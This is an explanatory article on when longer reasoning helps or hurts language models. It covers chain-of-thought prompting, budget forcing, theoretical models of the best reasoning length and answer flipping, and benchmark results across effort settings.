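# When longer reasoning helps or hurts language models

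## What "thinking longer" means for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, and since late 2024 the leading models have often written out long working before the answer. Developers call this working "reasoning" or "thinking", and many let users choose how much of it they want. More reasoning takes longer and costs more. It often improves the answer, sometimes changes nothing, and occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one. Studies of when each happens can seem to contradict one another, partly because "thinking longer" has several meanings.

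### One token at a time

A token is the unit of text a model produces at each step, about three quarters of an English word. To pick the next token, the model runs a fixed series of calculations over its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and over all the text so far, including everything it has already written. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, count the multiplications for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each new token takes about 1.72 billion multiplications for the weights and, by their formula, another 114,688 for each token already in the text. Once the text reaches about 15,000 tokens, processing it takes as many multiplications as the weights do, so the late tokens in a long piece of reasoning take more computation than the early ones.

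A model that must answer in a single token does one pass of calculation, whether the question is 3 + 6 or something that would take a person an hour. The obvious way to get more computation before the answer is to have the model write more text first. Test-time compute is computation spent on answering a question rather than on training the model.

Because each token depends on the ones before it, the wait is roughly the number of tokens divided by the speed at which the model generates them. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose company is designing a competing chip, measured the small model's speed on an NVIDIA B300 processor. It generated about 450 tokens a second with one user, and about 150 a second for each user when sixteen shared the processor. Larger models need more arithmetic per token.

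### The same sum with and without working

A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a model this problem with two different prompts. When the prompt contained a solved example with only the answer, the model immediately answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

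The wrong reply is four words, or about 5 tokens, and takes a twentieth of a second at 100 tokens a second. The right one is 33 words and numbers, or about 44 tokens, and takes just under half a second. Both waits are short, but OpenAI says in its developer guide that its current models may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At the same speed, 500 tokens take 5 seconds and 30,000 take five minutes.

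A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Wei and colleagues produced chains of thought without retraining any model. They put worked examples in the prompt, using eight for most of their arithmetic tests. The method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more, and on single-step problems it improved results very little or made them worse.

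Suppose the model continues reasoning after reaching the correct answer, 9. If it checks the sum again and still answers 9, the extra text is verbose overthinking. If it changes its answer to 27, which is wrong, the extra text is harmful overthinking. Inverse scaling is a pattern across many questions, in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, without needing examples in the prompt. Developers usually teach this through reinforcement learning. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, have the model write many attempts at each, and adjust its weights so that it is more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. In the simplest version, an attempt scores 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and nobody grades the steps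 in between.

Training a model to imitate written reasoning takes less compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an existing model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Their grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning more than the answers.

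Chain-of-thought prompting appeared in January 2022, and for more than two years it was largely a matter of wording the request. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. OpenAI reported large gains on mathematics and science tests but did not publish the method. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 and whose weights anyone could download. By 2026 it had become standard to offer an effort setting, with values such as low, high or max, that changes how much a model reasons without changing the model. OpenAI lists seven values, from none to max, though each model accepts only some of them.

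### Controlling the length from outside

A reasoning model ends its trace by writing an end-of-thinking marker, which is a token like any other, and then begins the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues used this marker to control how long a model reasons, a technique they named budget forcing. (A reasoning budget is the number of reasoning tokens a model is asked or allowed to use.) To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker when the trace reached a limit, sometimes adding "Final Answer:", so that the model had to answer from what it had written so far. To lengthen the reasoning, they blocked the marker and put the word "Wait" in its place, and the model continued as though it had written the word itself.

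In their example, the question was how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model went through the letters, counted 2 and was about to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and answered 3.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two ways to lengthen a trace. The first adds "Wait" a chosen number of times and lets the trace run on, up to the model's limit of 32,000 tokens. The second keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens, and only then allows the end-of-thinking marker. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces the marker with a specially trained token instead of an English word.

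Unlike budget forcing, which prompts the model for an answer, an ordinary cap on output can leave the customer with none. OpenAI warns that a request can hit such a cap before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays for the reasoning.

The technique also requires access to the text as the model generates it. Researchers have that access with open-weight models such as R1, but not with most commercial models. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens without showing them, and according to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, customers pay for all of the reasoning but see at most a summary. Outsiders can do little more than count the reasoning tokens and turn the effort setting up or down.

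### Scores and tests

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. If the model attempts each question several times, accuracy also depends on how those attempts are counted.

If five attempts at the apple problem give 27, 27, 9, 27 and 3, average accuracy is 20%. A majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, returns 27 and is wrong. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct, so this question counts as solved under pass@5. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right 30% of the time has a 76% chance of at least one correct answer in four tries. This helps a user only if there is some way to tell which attempt is correct. A verifier, which is an outside check on whether an answer is correct, can do this for some tasks,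 such as software with a suite of automatic tests, but most everyday questions don't have one.

Four tests recur in this literature. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly competition for strong school students. Researchers use the 30 problems from a given year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model carries out programming tasks in existing software projects. In Terminal-Bench, it completes tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Both software tests involve agents, which are models that work over many steps, running tools and reading the results before they continue.

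These tests are small. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared effort settings on eight current models. They made ten attempts at each AIME problem and four at each GPQA question, but only one run per setting on the software tasks, 89 from Terminal-Bench and 44 from SWE-Bench Pro. A gap of two or three software tasks between settings could easily be luck. The best models also solve nearly every AIME problem. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, averaged 96.7% on the 2026 problems at low effort, which leaves little room for more reasoning to improve the score.

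### Five comparisons that look alike

All five of the comparisons below can appear under the heading "more thinking against less". They hold different things fixed.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off or on | Whether the model may write a separate trace before the answer | Model and question |
| Forced short or forced long budget | The length that the experimenter imposes | Model and question, and often the opening of the trace |
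| A model's own short or long answers | The length that each trace happened to reach | Model and settings, and the question if the attempts are repeats |
| Low or high effort setting | The setting, and with it length, tool use and manner of working | Model, question and available tools |
| One long chain or several short ones | The arrangement of the tokens | Model, question and, in a fair test, total tokens |

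Switching reasoning off is a less clean experiment than it looks. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-terra scored 7.3% on AIME 2026 with reasoning off and 89.7% at low effort, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 79.7% with reasoning off to 72.3% at low. Sonnet's margins of error overlap, so the drop may be chance, but 79.7% is still higher than one would expect from a model answering competition problems without any working. Probably "off" removes only the separate trace, and the model can still write working into its visible reply. Nor does "on" guarantee reasoning, since Anthropic notes that its models may skip it on a given request at any effort level. The comparison is also becoming impossible on the newest systems. OpenAI rejects requests to set GPT-6.2 Astra's effort to none, and Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable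 5.2 among the models whose thinking is always on.

The main advantage of forced budgets is that the experimenter sets the length, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from harder questions drawing longer traces. But the intervention changes more than length, because a cut can land in the middle of a calculation and an inserted "Wait" reads like a hint that something has gone wrong. The experiment therefore measures the effect of interrupting or prodding a model, which may differ from the effect of reasoning that the model would have continued anyway.

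Researchers can compare a model's short and long answers without controlling their length. Models pick tokens partly at random, so twenty runs on one question give traces of different lengths, and researchers can check whether the shorter or longer ones are right more often. But a run that takes a wrong turn may end up both longer and wrong, without the length having caused the error. Comparing traces across different questions is even less reliable, because hard questions tend to draw longer reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues used this tendency when they treated trace length as a sign of difficulty in choosing their 1,000 training questions. A model can therefore score higher at a high effort setting even if, within every setting, its longer traces are wrong more often than its shorter ones.

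The control users have is an effort setting, which fixes less than the other controls do. Anthropic calls it soft guidance, with no guaranteed token count. Anthropic's *Effort* adds that the setting affects every token in a response, including tool calls, so an agent at low effort may run fewer commands as well as reason less. The same effort level can also mean different things at different developers. Sun and colleagues collected what several of them disclose about their methods. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions. Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning at a limit, which is a form of budget forcing. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Evaluators sometimes convert effort levels into token budgets themselves. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, documents a testing tool that turns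 "low" into a budget of 4,096 tokens and "high" into 16,000 for older Claude models that have no effort setting.

The last comparison is between one long chain and parallel sampling, in which the model produces several independent answers to the same question and one is chosen by majority vote or with a verifier. Later steps in a long chain can build on earlier ones or carry forward their mistakes, while parallel attempts are generated without access to one another. A fair test gives both methods the same total number of tokens, such as one chain of 8,000 or eight of 1,000, but the waiting time can still differ. At 100 tokens a second, the long chain takes 80 seconds, and the eight short ones take 10 if they run side by side. Some published comparisons also use different models for the two methods. When Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that one long chain beats voting, they compared their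 reasoning model with voting by the same model before it was trained on the 1,000 traces.

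## Theory: why extra steps help and when they should hurt

### Why written steps add power

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, with each layer working on the results of the layer below it. A longer text requires more multiplications, but they happen in parallel within the same layers. So the number of calculations the model can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before, is the same for every token.

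Some problems need more sequential steps than a transformer's fixed number of layers can provide. One example is tracking the order of five cups through a list of 1,000 instructions for rearranging them, where each instruction acts on the order the previous one left. One shortcut is to merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about ten rounds instead of 1,000, but the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same. If the model can write as it works, it can record the order of the cups after every instruction, so that each step needs only a small calculation. A transformer doesn't need to work step by step to add up 1,000 digits and give the last digit of the total, because the order of the additions doesn't matter and it can do them in parallel.

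*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without a chain of thought, such a transformer can solve only problems that a simple kind of fixed-depth circuit can solve, and the cup puzzle is not one of them. If the transformer first writes T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

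Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. Last-digit addition needed very few layers. On the other three tasks (rearrangements like the cups, repeated squaring, and computing a circuit's output), transformers that answered directly needed very many layers or failed altogether. Transformers that wrote out steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how many steps a transformer needs as a function of the input length, n tokens. Parts of their answer rest on standard but unproven conjectures about which problems are hard. The middle column below ignores constant factors.

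| Steps before the answer | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot follow every process that, like the cups, moves among a fixed number of states |
| About log n | About 10 | Slightly more at most |
| About n | About 1,000 | Can follow every such process |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

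Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. For an input of n tokens, n² steps are enough to decide whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way roads. With 1,000 input tokens, that is a million steps, which would take nearly three hours at 100 tokens a second. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that chains this long are probably impractical with a large model.

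In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. According to the overview of the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the written tokens record the machine's state and the tape's contents. The transformer adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position on the tape, then carries out the next step. With no limit on the length of the chain, it can imitate any Turing machine.

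These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights. They don't show that training finds those weights, which Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. The constructions also use idealised parts, such as attention split evenly among some tokens, with none on the rest. The impossibility results apply more directly to trained models, because if no weights can solve a problem, training can't find any that do. But these results hold only as inputs grow without limit, so a deep model may handle six rearrangements without writing anything. In the proofs, every written step is also correct, so a longer chain never does worse than a shorter one.

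### A best length when each step can fail

*When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that reasoning steps can go wrong. Its example is a sum such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7, which has six additions. A model can do one addition per step and take six steps, or do three per step and take two. In general, a model that does T additions in N steps does T/N additions per step.

At every step the model has to write down the right piece of the problem and then get the right result for it. Call the error rates σ and E. If one mistake anywhere ruins the answer, accuracy is

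A(N) = α[(1 − σ)(1 − E)]^N

where α is a constant that does not depend on N. Longer chains have smaller steps, which lowers E, but they also raise the bracket to a higher power.

Based on training small models, Wu and colleagues assume that σ depends on the whole task and not on the size of the step. When they compared steps of one addition with steps of twelve, the training error differed by a factor of about 3 for writing down the piece and about 10,000 for its result.

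In their simplest case, σ = T/C and E = T/(NM). Here C stands for the hardest task that training covers, and M for the model's capability, roughly the number of additions it can manage in one step. To find the best N, take the logarithm of A(N) and set its derivative to zero. Writing r for the error rate T/(NM), the condition is

r/(1 − r) = −ln(1 − σ) − ln(1 − r)

The left side is the gain from adding a step, which makes every step a little smaller. The right side is the loss from having one more step that must be correct. With few steps, r is large and the gain exceeds the loss. As N grows, the gain shrinks towards zero but the loss never drops below −ln(1 − σ), so the two sides cross exactly once. The error rate at the crossing, r\*, depends only on σ, and the best number of steps is N\* = T/(Mr\*). If σ were zero, there would be no peak and splitting the task further would always help.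 Long chains hurt in this theory because every step, however trivial, carries a fixed risk of being misstated.

A stronger model has a larger M, so its best chain is shorter. Harder tasks need longer chains, but not proportionally longer ones, because σ rises with T and makes each extra step riskier. When σ is small, N\* grows roughly with the square root of T. A task with four times as many additions then needs about twice as many steps, each twice as large.

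The simplest case gives a curve with the right shape, but its accuracies are too low. With α at 1, accuracy can never exceed e^(−T/M), which is 37% when T equals M, however finely the model splits the task. Wu and colleagues also prove that accuracy still peaks, and the peak still moves in the same way, under more general error rates, so an illustration can reasonably use one that falls faster as steps get smaller. Suppose that halving the size of a step quarters its error rate, so that E = (T/(NM))², and let T = 24, M = 30 and σ = 1%.

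| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36% | 69% | 82% | 85% | 82% | 71% | 52% |

The best length is 8 steps. Doubling the model's capability reduces it to 4 steps, with 92% accuracy, while doubling the task instead, with σ held at 1%, raises it to 16 steps, with 72% accuracy. Accuracy changes little near the best length. Using twice the best number of steps lowers accuracy by about 3 points here, and accuracy drops seriously only with far more steps than that.

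Wu and colleagues tested the idea on small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained to do such sums with a set number of additions per step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and the model shifted towards 5 steps without any instruction about length.

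The evidence from ordinary language models supports the same conclusion but is rougher. Wu and colleagues had models from the Qwen2.5 family write 60 solutions each to hard competition problems, and varied the length of the solutions by changing the worked examples in the prompt. The best length was 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 4 for the one with 72 billion. The trend of larger models doing best with fewer steps is more believable than either number, because the numbers come from only 30 questions per model, with solutions grouped into fairly wide bands of length. Wu and colleagues also chose the best band after seeing the scores, which exaggerates its advantage over the others.

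Two other studies found similar patterns. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at a certain length across a range of models and ten reasoning tasks. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning settled on longer chains for harder mathematics, and larger models settled on shorter chains than smaller ones in the same family. The training algorithm had little effect on the final length. This second study is weaker support because the length that models settle on in training may not be the one that gives the highest accuracy.

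A different argument also implies a best length. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as picking one of N possible answers, so N now counts answers rather than steps. They argue that the error in a single choice among m options grows as m^(2/d), where d measures how many independent ways the model's internal representation of the text can vary. A chain of thought replaces one big choice with a series of smaller ones, whose errors add up.

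With d = 3, the value used for illustration, and 4,096 possible answers, the error in arbitrary units is 256 for a direct answer, 32 for two choices among 64 options, 16 for four choices among 8, and 15 for six choices among 4. It rises to 19 for twelve choices between 2 options. With only 4 possible answers, the error is 2.5 for a direct answer and 3.2 for two yes-or-no choices, so any splitting hurts on a small enough task.

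The best number of options per step in this theory is e^(d/2). That is about 4.5 for d = 3 but 148 for d = 10, so the advice on how finely to reason depends heavily on d, which is hard to estimate. The comparison also uses upper bounds on the errors, and actual errors may be lower. Nadgir and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about difficulty. They reject the idea that hard problems necessarily involve long reasoning, because in their formula the most that reasoning can gain depends on the number of possible answers and on d, not on the length of the chain. Still, in both theories the best length depends on the task, and going past it lowers accuracy.

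### When answers can flip

Neither theory accounts well for models revising their answers. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as just another way to split up a task, and their formula doesn't allow a later step to correct a mistake. Reasoning models do revise their answers, and a revision can fix a mistake or introduce one.

The following flip model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the model has a current answer at every point in its reasoning. Each extension of the reasoning corrects a wrong answer with probability g and spoils a right one with probability h. If accuracy is a before the extension, afterwards it is

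a + g(1 − a) − ha

Accuracy stops changing when corrections equal losses, which happens at a = g/(g + h). With g = 0.10 and h = 0.02, accuracy levels off at 83%.

If this model starts at 50% accuracy on a hard set of questions, one extension raises its accuracy to 54%. The extension corrects a tenth of the wrong answers, which adds 5 points, and makes a fiftieth of the right answers wrong, which removes 1 point. On an easy set where the model starts at 95%, the same extension adds 0.5 points and removes 1.9, so accuracy falls to 93.6%. After ten extensions, accuracy is 74% on the hard set and 87% on the easy set.

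The model is five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it still loses accuracy on the easy set, where right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. To break even at 95% accuracy, g would have to be 19 times h. Someone who tested only hard questions would therefore conclude that longer reasoning helps, and someone who tested only easy ones would conclude that it hurts, even though g and h are the same for both sets.

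Researchers have tested this arithmetic in the related case where a model gets another try at a question. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defines measures of how often the model keeps a right answer (1 − h) and how often it corrects a wrong one (g). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recurrence from these two rates. After t rounds, the distance to the resting point is (1 − g − h)^t times the starting distance. They estimated the rates from one round of re-asking, then predicted accuracy over five rounds for eight models and eight sets of questions. The predictions followed the measured curves closely, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

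In that experiment, the model saw only its previous answer at each round, which makes constant flip rates plausible. But in a long chain of thought, the model rereads everything it has written and may stick to an early mistake. Yang and colleagues say their theory does not cover long chains. The rates also vary between questions. Once the model has fixed its easy mistakes, the wrong answers that remain are the hardest to fix, so g for the whole set should fall over time.

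With a single g and a single h that add up to less than 1, accuracy can only move in one direction, towards its resting point. When g and h vary across questions, average accuracy can rise and then fall, because the model may quickly correct its answers to one group of questions while slowly spoiling its answers to another. So a peak in a measured curve doesn't by itself show that errors accumulate across steps in the way Wu and colleagues describe.

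### When to stop

More reasoning may raise accuracy and still not be worth doing. *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, a paper from the late 1980s on how machines should ration their own reasoning, credits this idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1952 Good distinguished rationality that ignores the time and effort of thinking (Type I) from rationality that takes them into account (Type II). Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a theory of the value of computation, which they defined as the expected improvement in the outcome minus the loss from doing the computation, usually from delay. A system should stop when no available computation has a positive value. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those that take too much time for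 what they gain, and those that cannot make a difference, which include verbose overthinking.

The flip model shows how the rule works. If a right answer is worth v and an extension costs c, another extension pays as long as

v[g(1 − a) − ha] > c

Suppose a right answer is worth a dollar and each extension costs a cent. On the hard set, the first extension adds 4 points of accuracy, worth 4 cents on average. Each later extension adds 12% less than the one before, so the twelfth would add just under a point, worth less than the cent it costs. The model should therefore stop after eleven, at about 75% accuracy, although further extensions would keep raising accuracy towards 83%. On the easy set, it should not extend at all. Extensions also take time, and if the task changes while the model thinks, the delay can make the answer wrong.

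The rule is hard to apply because a user rarely knows g, h or the chance that the current answer is right, and estimating them takes time too. Looking only one extension ahead can also mislead the user. In the cup puzzle, following half the list may bring the model no closer to a right answer, so each early stretch of reasoning looks worthless on its own, even though the full reasoning solves the problem.

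Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 for a procedure that can stop at any time and return the best result it has found so far. A route planner, for example, can find one route quickly and then use any remaining time to look for shorter ones. Later work distinguished these interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which get their time limit in advance and need a result only by then. A reasoning model given its token budget in advance resembles a contract algorithm, but cutting off its trace without warning treats it as an interruptible one.

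The classical theory assumes that an anytime algorithm's result never gets worse as the algorithm runs. The route planner can easily ensure this because it can measure the length of each route and keep the old one unless the new one is shorter.

A language model with a reliable verifier can have the same protection, because it can keep the answer that passes and ignore whatever it writes afterwards. In the flip model, this sets h to zero and raises the resting point to 100%. With g still at 0.10, ten extensions take the hard set from 50% to 83% and the easy set from 95% to 98%. When Yang and colleagues gave their models a perfect check on each answer, accuracy also rose quickly towards 100%.

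A model without a verifier may answer 9 and later answer 27. Both answers remain in its text, but if the model cannot identify the better one, it has no sound basis for selecting 9 over 27. Stopping it later can then return a worse answer than stopping it earlier.

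## Test scores as the reasoning budget rises

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it included a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME against test-time compute. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by a given factor. Four months later, DeepSeek reported large gains in mathematics and coding for R1 over the model it had started from. R1 has different weights as well as longer reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

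Longer reasoning tends to help with mathematics and coding. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues (2024) pooled published comparisons of answers with and without a chain of thought, and found that the gains came mostly from mathematics and symbolic tasks. They studied models that wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. Models since trained to reason still gain very different amounts from task to task.

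### What a straight line costs

Suppose that accuracy rises by 5 points each time the reasoning doubles in length, starting from 1,000 tokens.

| Reasoning tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained so far | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Extra tokens for the latest 5 points | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Wait at 100 tokens a second | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | 80 s | 160 s |

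Each doubling of the reasoning budget from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens adds 5 points to the test score, for a total gain of 20. The last doubling takes 8,000 more tokens, and gaining another 5 points would take 16,000 more. On a chart with a logarithmic token axis, all of these steps look the same size.

One current model comes close to this rate. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows models seven pictures from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a moving vehicle with a pendulum and a balloon in its cabin. The model must work out what happened outside at each of six steps, for example that the vehicle braked while turning left, and an answer counts only if all six steps are right. On 200 of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.5% at low effort, 67.0% at medium and 74.0% at high, using an average of 472, 1,218 and 3,287 reasoning tokens. It gained about 5.5 points per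 doubling of reasoning tokens from low to medium effort, and 4.9 from medium to high.

At medium effort, Sol used about 10,000 extra tokens for each additional question it solved, counting the extra reasoning on all the questions. At high effort, it used about 30,000. If the trend continued, reaching 84% would take around 13,000 tokens per question. Three settings are too few to establish a straight-line trend, though, and no such trend can continue past 100%.

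### From more than 20 points to almost nothing

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave GPT-5.4 shuffled statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", that together ordered between 4 and 1,024 people in a line. They then asked whether the person at one end stood in front of the person at the other. With reasoning off, the model answered 77.1% of 1,800 questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. At low effort, it wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning and scored 97.7%. It scored 99.4% at medium effort and 99.9% at high effort.

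GPT-5.4's score rises by only 2 points from low to high effort, but its mistakes fall from about 41 at low effort to 11 at medium and one or two at high. It used about twice as many tokens at high effort as at low. The drop in mistakes may matter a good deal to someone who acts on every answer without checking it.

The questions may not need long reasoning, even though the lists are long. If Amy is at the front, only one statement mentions her, and it puts her in front of somebody. That is enough to show that she is in front of the person at the far end. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. Finding one sentence in a list isn't a serial problem of the kind that requires a transformer to write out steps, but GPT-5.4 still did much better when it could write. The theory of sequential steps therefore can't explain every gain from reasoning. Writing may also help a model search a long text.

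On other tests, scores rise much less as the reasoning budget grows. The ActiveVision test, from *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks such as following a tangled rope or counting the separate fields in an aerial view. GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85 questions with reasoning off and 9 at the highest setting, at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), models read a word in a sentence and pick its meaning from a list of dictionary senses. GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% at low effort and 95.6% at the highest effort.

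| Test | Questions | Model | Lowest setting tested | Highest setting tested | Change in points | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in a line | 1,800 | GPT-5.4 | 77.1% (none) | 99.9% (high) | +22.8 | Very unlikely |
| CaveBench | 200 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% (low) | 74.0% (high) | +14.5 | Very unlikely |
| CaveBench | 200 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% (low) | 8.0% (high) | −7.5 | Unlikely |
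| ActiveVision | 85 | GPT-5.5 | 2.4% (none) | 10.6% (xhigh) | +8.2 | Possibly |
| Word senses | 4,861 | GPT-5 Nano | 77.0% (low) | 84.3% (high) | +7.3 | Very unlikely |
| Word senses | 4,861 | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% (low) | 95.6% (xhigh) | +0.6 | Possibly |
| Word senses | 4,861 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2% (low) | 91.8% (xhigh) | −0.4 | Easily |

The last column is a rough check that treats the two scores as independent samples. The standard error of a score p on N questions is √(p(1 − p)/N), or 3.5 points for a score of 50% on 200 questions. Both settings used the same questions, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller. For Sol on CaveBench, the rise from low to high effort is well beyond sampling error, but neither of the two steps between them would be convincing alone.

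The rows start at different reasoning levels. A curve that starts at "low" rather than "none" will tend to look flatter because it omits the first stretch of reasoning, which often raises scores the most, as it did for GPT-5.6-terra on AIME.

### When there is little left to gain

A model that already gets nearly everything right can't improve much. Philippov and colleagues compared seven models across effort settings, and the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, gained the most. Its score rose 7.3 points, nearly all of it between low and medium effort. GPT-5 Mini, which started at 89.9%, gained 0.8 points. The scores of the five models that started above 92% rose or fell by less than a point.

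The ceiling on this test is probably below 100%, because the right answer is sometimes in doubt. Philippov and colleagues had three professional lexicographers independently review 363 disputed items, and all three chose the same sense for only 124. The corrected answer key changed 211 labels and dropped 56 items that the reviewers could not settle. For example, in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth," the reviewers changed the sense of "study" from the activity of investigating to the written report.

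The same GPT-5.5 answers score 85.4% against the oldest of three answer keys, 91.8% against a later revision and 95.6% against the corrected one. Correcting the answer key thus added about 10 points, while raising the reasoning effort from low to the top setting added 0.6. The final correction may favour GPT-5.5 a little, because Philippov and colleagues chose items for review where that model disagreed with the old key. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after they chose the items, gained 3.3 points from the final correction, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8.

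GPT-5.5 reaches 98.7% when the scoring treats closely related senses as the same, so most of its mistakes under stricter scoring are about fine distinctions, which trained lexicographers also dispute. More reasoning won't help much with a question that has no agreed answer, and a flat curve near the top of a test can mean that the test no longer measures the model's ability.

The extra reasoning still raises the cost of labelling a million words with GPT-5.5 from $5,040 at low effort to $10,700 at the highest. If the gain of 0.6 points is real, the extra money buys 6,000 more correct labels at about 94 cents each, compared with half a cent per label at low effort. For Gemma 4 31B, an open model, turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 92.4% to 93.4% and the cost per million words from $35 to $368. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the money depends on how much a wrong label costs the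 user.

### What reasoning cannot supply

Three people averaged 96.1% on the ActiveVision test, at about 34 seconds a question, so the questions have clear answers. GPT-5.5 got 76 of the 85 questions wrong at its highest reasoning setting, even though it wrote about 22,500 tokens per question. Claude Fable 5 did no better when Zhang and colleagues spent 31 times as much per question on it, and it solved only 3 questions at its highest setting.

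Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to perception. A model of this kind converts a picture into a fixed series of tokens once, before it starts to reason. It can refer back to those tokens later, but if they don't record which strand of rope passes over which, longer reasoning can't recover that information. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 solved 2 questions with the picture and 2 with the question text alone, so the picture doesn't seem to have helped at that setting.

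The mistakes also look more like visual errors than errors that accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. On three of the tasks, the model has to follow a path and list what it passes in order. Across 18 runs with different models and settings, no model completed any path correctly, and most attempts went wrong within the first two steps. If the main problem were a small risk of error at every step, as in the theory of Wu and colleagues, many attempts would have got further before failing.

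On two tasks that ask which parts of a pair of images differ, extra effort made GPT-5.5 less likely to report a difference but no better at identifying real ones. With reasoning off, it missed 73% of the real differences and reported a difference in 21% of the places where there was none. At medium effort and above, it reported no false differences but missed every real one.

Giving the models tools provides better evidence that length was not the main limit. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 questions without tools and 32 (37.6%) when it could write and run its own image-processing code. It wrote almost the same number of tokens per question in both cases, about 22,900 with tools. The code could measure things in the picture that the model couldn't make out. It didn't help with following paths, where GPT-5.5 solved 1 question in 25 with or without tools. In one case, the code jumped from one strand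 to another that crossed it, and the model submitted the result without correcting the error.

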